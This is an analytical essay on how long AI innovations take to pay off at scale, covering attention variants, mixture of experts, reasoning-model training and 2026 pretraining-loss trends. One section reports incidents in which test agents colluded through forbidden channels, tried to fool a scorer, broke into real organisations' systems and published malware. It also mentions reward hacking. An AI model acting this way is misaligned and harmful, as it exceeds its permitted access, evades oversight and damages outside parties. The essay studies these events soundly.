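multi-query attention: n/(dh) + 1/d + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d the length of each word-piece's representation and b the number of texts the chip processes together. If n and d are both 1,024, h is 8 and b is 128, the ratio falls from about 1.0 to 0.13.

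Sharing keys and values across attention heads saves very little memory in a small model. One of Shazeer's test models had six layers with eight heads each. At two bytes per number, its keys and values for a 2,048-token text take up about 50 megabytes. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each and needs almost 10 gigabytes for a text of the same length. Sharing would reduce this to about 100 megabytes, so one chip could serve many more users at once.

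Shazeer tested multi-query attention on models with about 200 million parameters that each took two or three hours to train. Quality fell slightly, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 29.9 to 30.2 on a language benchmark. But the time to generate each word-piece of a translation fell about twelvefold, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

The method therefore looked weak only to people who judged it by prediction error. Josephson attributes its slow start to the small models of 2019. A critic replying to Josephson's essay on the forum LessWrong suggests that people didn't care much about the cost of generating text at the time, and points out that anyone could have predicted the benefit for large models from first principles. The critic has the better case, because the 2019 paper already included the formula above and the twelvefold speed-up. No product yet had enough users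 to make the saving valuable.

Google used multi-query attention in PaLM in April 2022, almost two and a half years after the paper that introduced it. Falcon and StarCoder, both open models, also use it. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) then found a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. It is almost as fast as multi-query attention and loses less quality, and Meta adopted it in later Llama models. Ainslie and colleagues also showed how to convert an existing model with 5% of its original training compute, so developers don't have to wait for the next model to get the saving.

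### Two sizes of nanoGPT

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort innovations into scale-invariant and scale-dependent ones. They estimated each method's gain from published results, then tested some of the methods on nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every model trained for 50,000 steps. They counted compute in training steps, so a compute-equivalent gain below 1 means a method needed more steps than the baseline to reach the same loss.

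They classed three of the methods they tested as scale-invariant. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, rotary encoding marks word order by rotating queries and keys, and FlashAttention reorganises the calculation to move less data to and from memory. Sparse attention, which compares each word-piece with only some of the earlier ones, counts as scale-dependent.

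| Method | Class | Estimate from earlier papers | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Invariant | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Invariant | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Invariant | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Invariant | None | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
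| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | Not tested | Not tested |

The scale-dependent methods were clearly harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification. But the combined gain of the scale-invariant methods fell by almost half between the two sizes, although by definition it should have stayed about the same.

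Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. If a straight line through each pair of results on logarithmic axes were extended to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, multi-query attention would make training 34 times more efficient, and a model with the three scale-invariant methods would need about 800 times more compute than one without them. Neither figure is plausible. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps that the full-size nanoGPT takes to converge.

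The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. The baseline's lowest loss was 3.542, while multi-query attention reached 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418. Both methods matched the baseline's loss within the 50,000 steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, not 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, the published gains understate how well both methods did in the larger model.

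Sanderson and colleagues also notice that all their scale-dependent methods change the attention mechanism, a pattern that would help forecasters if it held. They suspect it could be a coincidence. Mixture of experts doesn't fit the pattern well, because it normally replaces the feed-forward network and leaves attention unchanged.

### Does the gain from mixture of experts grow?

Gundlach and colleagues disagree with this classification. They treat mixture of experts as a constant gain of about 2×, based on earlier comparisons, most of which found gains of 2× or less. They did not test it themselves, and they call for a dedicated study. Forethought argues that the gain is strongly scale-dependent and probably larger. If so, scale-dependent methods would account for more than the 88% of past progress that Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

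Researchers could settle this by training dense models and mixture-of-experts models on the same data at many levels of compute, with the best settings for each, and measuring the gain at every level. They should then predict the result of a much larger run and do that run to check the prediction.

Tian and colleagues, who work for the Chinese company Ant Group, did almost exactly this in 2025. They trained over 300 models, mostly with between 10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOP, and found that the gain grew with compute for every design they tried. Their formula for it is

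gain = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), with α = a + d log C

C is the training compute and G measures how finely the design divides its experts. Â is roughly the share of experts that run, plus 0.016. The fitted constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. Because Â is less than one, a more negative exponent means a larger gain, and the exponent becomes more negative as C grows. With base 10 for C and base 2 for G, which reproduces their published prediction, the formula gives:

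| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1% of experts run, finely divided (G = 12) | 25% of experts run, coarsely divided (G = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.9× | 1.4× |
| 10^20 | 4.6× | 1.7× |
| 10^22 | 7.2× | 2.1× |

The last row extrapolates beyond the experiments, so they tested it with the 17.5-billion-parameter model described earlier. Training that model took about 5×10^21 FLOP, 17 times more than the largest run used to fit the formula. Its loss was within about 0.01 of that of a dense model that used seven times as much compute, and its average test score was slightly higher (45.5 against 44.0).

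This is good evidence that the gain depends on scale. But the gain grows only 1.26-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, while the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows 2.4-fold. The 2× estimate is also reasonable for coarser designs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may behave differently.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% saving at 10^20 FLOP, a gain of 1.7×, while Forethought cites another study's estimate of 20× at the same compute. Tian and colleagues attribute that study's higher estimates partly to its sparser design and its use of the same training settings at every scale.

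Mixture-of-experts models look weak when they are small enough. In more than 2,000 training runs, Li and colleagues found that mixtures with 10 or 20 million active parameters never beat dense models, whatever the settings. At 50 million and above, even badly designed mixtures often beat dense models. When the team trained the smallest models on 5 to 20 times more data, their results came close to those of the 50-million models, so the problem was too little training rather than small size itself.

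### Forecasting from a series of small runs

The critic on LessWrong argues that small experiments need only predict a method's value at large scale, even if the method does badly in those experiments. The critic notes that researchers found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with runs of about 10^19 FLOP or less, roughly what one modern H100 chip can do in an hour. But these three are famous because their effects were large, and smaller improvements may be harder to detect with so little compute.

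Tian and colleagues predicted their sevenfold gain from a series of progressively larger runs. Another commenter on Josephson's essay points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments a thousand times smaller.

Such forecasts can also be badly wrong. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues varied model size and the number of experts, and concluded that mixtures would lose their advantage beyond a certain scale. Tian and colleagues think they reached this conclusion because every model was trained on the same amount of data. Mixtures need more data than dense models, so the larger ones were undertrained. A forecaster who relied on this careful study would have dismissed a method that became standard within about three years.

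Stopping a run early causes a similar error. In the comparison between the two large models, the dense model's loss fell faster at first, and the mixture-of-experts model caught up later.

Most changes to the transformer seem to keep about the same value as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together, including rotary encoding and the newer normalisation, and the slope of the scaling curve hardly changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. The gain from all four grows only about 1.1-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, by the same calculation as for the transformer and the LSTM. Small tests should work well for changes like these. A few methods lose value as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering out poor training data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it.

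As with GPT-3, loss does not fully predict ability here. The two large models had almost the same loss, but the dense model scored 48.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and the mixture-of-experts model scored 35.7. Someone who wanted to predict a dangerous capability would have to test for it directly at each scale.

### Why developers may know first

Large developers already test methods at increasing scales. In a 2025 podcast that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said that researchers look at many ideas, keep those that work at small scale, try them at medium scale and then in larger experiments, and put the survivors into the next model. A strict version of this process would reject a method that worsens performance in the smallest test, so a developer also needs to notice when that effect shrinks as the models grow.

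A series of four test runs at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP uses about 1.1×10^22 FLOP in total, or 0.01% of a 10^26 FLOP run. A leading company could therefore test a hundred ideas for about 1% of the compute of its largest model. By the critic's conversion, one series takes over a thousand hours on an H100. A university could probably run that for one promising method, but not for a hundred candidates.

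Tom Davidson has argued, against Josephson, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments without many runs at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which few others can match. Both can be right, since extrapolation may work well for researchers who have enough compute to run medium-sized experiments.

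The developer's recognition date is then when its medium-sized runs show a growing gain. Outsiders can recognise the method soon afterwards only if the developer publishes those runs, as Ant Group's team did.

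## Reasoning models: from first release to imitation within months

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed that o1's score on a mathematics competition rose steadily with more training. It disclosed little about the method, but rivals had comparable models within months. Less than two years after the release, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests.

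### How checked answers train a model to reason

DeepSeek described its own version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. DeepSeek started from its mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 and went through these steps 10,400 times:

1. Take 32 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and have the model write 16 attempts at each, with the reasoning first and the answer last.
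2. Check every answer with an ordinary program, which compares it with the known result or runs the model's code on test cases. Right answers earn a reward, and so does keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.
3. Compare each attempt's reward with the rewards of all 16 attempts at the same question.
4. Adjust the model's weights slightly, so that attempts with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less probable.

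Step 3 gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

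The model learns to reason without being shown how. Attempts that include some checking, or a second approach after the first fails, are right more often, so training makes those habits more common. As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's attempts became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The share of problems it solved in one attempt on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek corrected this with further training and released the result as R1 in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1.

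### Thirty-two years or four months

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* traces the adjustment in step 4 to policy-gradient methods, which date from 1992. Two other ingredients appeared in 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting helps language models solve harder problems by asking them to work step by step. In self-taught reasoning, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle.

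| Start | Until R1 matched o1 (January 2025) | Until agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients, 1992 | 32 years | 34 years |
| Step-by-step prompting and self-taught reasoning, 2022 | About 3 years | About 4½ years |
| Release of o1, September 2024 | 4 months | 22 months |

The total lag is best measured from 2022. Starting with policy gradients in 1992 would be too early, because they apply to anything that learns by trial and error and nothing about them then pointed to language models. By 2022, self-taught reasoning had the essential combination of a language model, written reasoning and selection of the reasoning that led to right answers. The lag for convolutional networks starts in 1989 for the same reason. Forecasters had usable warning only from September 2024, because the 2022 results did not show how far the method would go. OpenAI's staff may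 have known sooner, since the company had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

Freethink argues that the new thing in each of AI's recent breakthroughs was a source of data, and that for reasoning models the source was "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers. But people had calculators and compilers long before 1992. A better candidate for the missing piece is a language model that is sometimes right. If a model solves a problem in 15.6% of its attempts, as DeepSeek's did on the AIME before training, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93% of the time. If it succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, the figure is 1.6%, and nearly all the computation teaches it nothing. (This treats all problems as equally hard, which they aren't.)

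DeepSeek's own failures support this explanation. It first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they did not improve meaningfully. But size was not the whole obstacle, and these first small tests were misleading, as they had been for mixture of experts. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi that reached 56.4% on the AIME through reinforcement learning alone.

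### What reasoning is worth in compute

Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's older models, then read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On a set of very hard science questions, this was about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Estimates from other tests and from a pair of Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

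This compute-equivalent gain differs from the earlier ones because part of it comes from using more compute for each answer. One Claude model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length. For Claude, better training and longer answers contributed about equally, or roughly 3× each if the total is 10×. Epoch AI considers the total gain plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. That is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2× for the transformer, but not with the 352× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2023.

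The gain also depends heavily on the task. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken. Performance improved most in mathematics and programming, probably because a program can check the answers.

Later evidence suggests that reasoning models changed the pace of progress as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of trend to early data and tests how well each predicts later data. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: a combined index of many tests, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, with a jump between them. At the faster rate, a capability six years away on the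 old trend would be two or three years away, even without the jump.

Progress on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, had not sped up. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer answers over the same few months, so Epoch AI can't separate the effects of the two.

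### The chips were already there

Reasoning models are a clear case of a compute overhang, since developers already had enough chips to scale the method up. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and then R1 on 512 chips in a total of less than twelve days. Including the preparation of training examples, the work used 147,000 chip-hours, at a rental cost of $294,000. That added only about 5% to the chip-hours already spent on training DeepSeek-V3. A developer with enough chips to pretrain a leading model could therefore increase its reinforcement learning many times over without buying more.

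According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for reasoning training. At that pace, compute for reasoning training would grow a thousandfold a year, while training compute as a whole was growing about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI put R1's reinforcement learning at about 6×10^23 FLOP, when the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10^26. The difference is a factor of about 170. The overhang determines how long it takes to close:

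at tenfold every four months: log₁₀(170) × 4 ≈ 9 months

at fourfold a year: ln(170) / ln(4) ≈ 3.7 years

The compute calculated from DeepSeek's chip-hours is about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate, and using it would add two or three months to the first figure. With either estimate, a forecast based on the usual growth of training compute would have given a date years too late, as it did for GPT-3.

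In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers were still spending little on this stage, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were quickly raising their spending toward hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Soon after R1 came out, Epoch AI predicted much better results as laboratories raised these budgets by a few orders of magnitude, and one of its researchers expected AI progress to accelerate in 2025. Epoch AI's later analysis of the trends supports this for mathematics and programming.

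An overhang can only be used up once. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had already used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies' existing chips left room for about 30 times more. The main limit by then was a shortage of "environments", the tasks and automatic checks on which a model practises, rather than chips, although Redwood Research expected developers to catch up soon.

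In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also expected the rapid growth to end. Using OpenAI's published results, he calculated that a model typically needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to improve as much as it would with 100 times more computation per answer. A developer that had done almost no reinforcement learning could achieve that increase in little more than a year at o3's pace. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget and grows fourfold a year, the same increase would take more than six years.

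### Why rivals caught up, and what they still lacked

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares reasoning models to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others know that the effort will pay off. They also learn from published hints, gossip and researchers who change jobs. The essay reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Similarly, a small academic team had earlier come close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and before its full design was public.

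The four months between o1 and R1 probably overstate how fast DeepSeek worked. The company had a head start because it had published the comparison of attempts in step 3 in 2024. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, in which case the true gap was longer than four months.

Imitators can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its own reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for the same model trained with reinforcement learning alone. At six operations per parameter per token, the distillation took about 2×10^21 FLOP, or roughly $4,000 in chip rental. That figure excludes the cost of the base model and of producing the examples, but DeepSeek released R1 for free,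 so anyone could generate more examples.

According to media reports cited in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), researchers at OpenAI thought R1 had benefited in the same way, from training on their models' outputs. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but denies deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pretraining.

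After R1, many groups announced cheap improvements, but not all of them were real. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several small models made by applying more reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. One team had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Most of the other models showed no significant improvement either, and only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. The AIME has just 30 problems a year, so a single lucky answer adds more than three percentage points. A forecaster who took every announcement at face value would have overestimated how fast the method was spreading.

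Rivals mostly lacked compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Most of a laboratory's compute goes into experiments, and a rival that copies a published idea still has to run them. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leaders moved further ahead.

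Distillation narrows this gap but probably doesn't close it. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score but far below R1's. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and a leading company can keep its best model private. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold, which is less than the tenfold difference between the companies. It can save much more on a narrow ability, which is worrying if that ability is dangerous.

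### From o1 to the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the events of 7 to 13 July for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking a hacking test and were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then joined the attack.

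Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, which led to the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the main model involved was an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

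OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. In all four, a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet, although the test instructions said it had no access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

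Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had been reckless. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal what they had done.

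Reasoning training was only part of what made these events possible. The agents also relied on better base models, software that let them use computers, and the ability to keep working for many hours (about 10 to 34 in Anthropic's cases). People had mistakenly given them impossible tasks and an open connection. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests.

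The link may be more direct, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, whether or not it is what the developer wanted. For example, when DeepSeek used a second model to judge how helpful answers were, the rewards kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Agents that try to trick a scorer instead of doing the task seem to be doing a more capable version of the same thing. But Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Examples appeared in the model's reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on.

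### What outsiders could see in between

About 22 months passed between the release of o1 and the attack on Hugging Face. Several signs of trouble appeared in that time, but outsiders learned of most of them late:

| Event | Date | Months after o1 | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI | November 2025 | 14 | At once |
| A Claude model breaks into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | 16 | September 2026 |
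| The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed first | April 2026 | 19 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents use unapproved message boards in training | May 2026 | 20 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 22 | Later that month |

The November report was the clearest public warning. In Fortune, Smith (2025) quoted Anthropic's claim that the attack described in the report was the first documented case of its kind. The report's readers knew, eight months before July, that AI could do most of the work of a serious cyberattack. They had less reason to expect that agents would attack a company without being told to.

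Evidence of that second problem came later, in a June progress report by METR (2026) that rated incidents by how far agents had knowingly exceeded their limits and how much they had done to avoid detection. Its examples included breaking out of test environments. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem was not confined to one laboratory's training. The public therefore had weeks or a few months of specific warning about this danger, after more than a year in which only the general direction was clear.

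The January case also shortens the lag to 16 months after o1, if the relevant capability is breaking into real systems without instructions to attack them. Anthropic did not find the incident until August. Before then, anyone using the available records would have dated the capability to April at the earliest and overestimated the warning time by at least three months. Anthropic's checks before release had also missed the problem, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

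## AI-assisted research and the fall in pretraining loss in 2026

While reasoning models spread, pretraining hardly improved, at least at OpenAI. In early 2026, the rate at which the company's models improved at predicting text rose about sevenfold. By then, AI systems were also doing part of the research. If they caused the speedup, the time discoveries took to become dangerous at scale when only people did research is a poor guide to how long future discoveries will take.

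### How to read the loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word-piece of a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every word-piece in the test text, and the loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

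Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 to three correct word-pieces. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (0.69, 1.39 and 0.92), which is 1.0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.7. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely word-pieces.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, covers 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. The last column below is e^(−loss), the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the right word-piece.

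| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

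The slow line makes the early decline look steadier than it was. GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, more than the line's whole decline from late 2022 to early 2026, so the loss was nearly flat for most of that period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3.

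AI kept improving during those flat years. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

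The measurement itself is open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into word-pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new method produced 5% fewer pieces, for example, each would be longer on average, and an equally good model would have a loss about 0.045 higher, enough to hide two years of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. An uncorrected change in 2024 could make progress in the slow period look slower than it was, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

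### More compute, or old work arriving late

Steady growth in compute is the simplest explanation, but it should not make the loss fall faster over time. The transformer's loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the remaining avoidable loss, and the falls get smaller.

The same law gives a rough estimate of how much more compute, or equivalent improvement in methods, it takes to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76. With the slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small models, it takes about 7 times as much compute if a perfect predictor could reach a loss of zero, and about 130 times as much if it could get no lower than 0.5. Nobody knows the true floor for this text. Three years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 125, so a developer that suddenly put three years of growth into pretraining might achieve the whole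 reduction without any new method. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely show whether the fall came from more compute or better methods.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks something like this happened. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, it had a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used its spare chips for a few progressively larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for this, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months.

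gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations have to beat it. It fits the flat years well. It also changes the rate that a forecaster should extrapolate. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or 0.06 a year. If the fall in 2026 was mostly catching up, that average is a better guide than 0.156. Some of OpenAI's methods would then have had an unusually long lag, because they had to wait for a large run that worked.

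### Data or methods

Better data is another possible explanation for the fall in loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected an open training recipe (including the architecture, the rule for adjusting the weights and the training settings) and an open text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests because losses aren't fairly comparable between models trained on different texts.

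At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× and the newer recipes gave 3.7×. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections draw on scrapes of the whole web and use trained programs to choose the pages that improve a model most. Byrnes's rough division of nanochat's savings also attributes more to data (8×) than to learning methods (5×).

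The result is convincing for small models but is weaker evidence about OpenAI's models. Both the 2019 and the 2025 recipes are for transformers, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the transformer itself, the largest scale-dependent innovation of the past decade. Patel and Han also think that newer recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible. Large runs can fail because the updates to the weights grow out of control or the chips run out of memory, and methods that prevent these failures have almost no value at 10^19 FLOP. Careful data filtering probably matters less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

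OpenAI's record tracks loss on computer code. Adding more code to the training mix will lower that loss even if the model gets no better at anything else, so part of the fall could come from a change in the mix.

### Is AI speeding up the research?

People at AI companies report that AI makes them faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several figures. Technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic reported about 4 times for one of its models. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. More code is not the same as more discoveries, but in one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase in code implies a gain of more than 2 times for individual researchers.

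METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers from the assessment that AI labour has already about doubled the pace of progress, and that a shortage of chips for experiments hasn't held it back.

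In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, which is that the company may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. On Epoch AI's combined index of capability tests, OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If reasoning models had doubled the rate of progress and AI-assisted research had then doubled it again, one might expect a company to be moving at four times its old pace, but neither is. The rumour that Anthropic copied o1 within weeks doesn't refute this explanation, because the company could have copied the method well before running it at full scale.

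Reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Help from AI could, but OpenAI's forecast suggests the largest effect is yet to come. According to overfeed.news, the company says pretraining could conceivably see an "avalanche" of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, similar to the recent one in mathematics. On the public evidence, delayed scaling and better data and methods are enough to explain the 2026 fall, and AI-assisted research probably added to it by an amount nobody outside the company can measure.

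### Where improvements come from in a public contest

Such research is easier to examine in the NanoGPT speedrun, where every record comes with its code. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, classified all 77 records that 36 contributors had set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

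| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | FlashAttention 3 |
| Adapted from existing work with large changes | 3.0× | Skip connections from an image network |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× | Muon, a rule for adjusting the weights |

The three speed-ups multiply, so logarithms give each one's share of the total. Ideas that already existed account for about 86% of it. METR did not record how old these ideas were, so the average lag can't be calculated from its study, but their ages clearly varied a lot. One record gained 30% by switching to a newly released library, while another combined a 2017 idea about representing words with recent work by DeepSeek.

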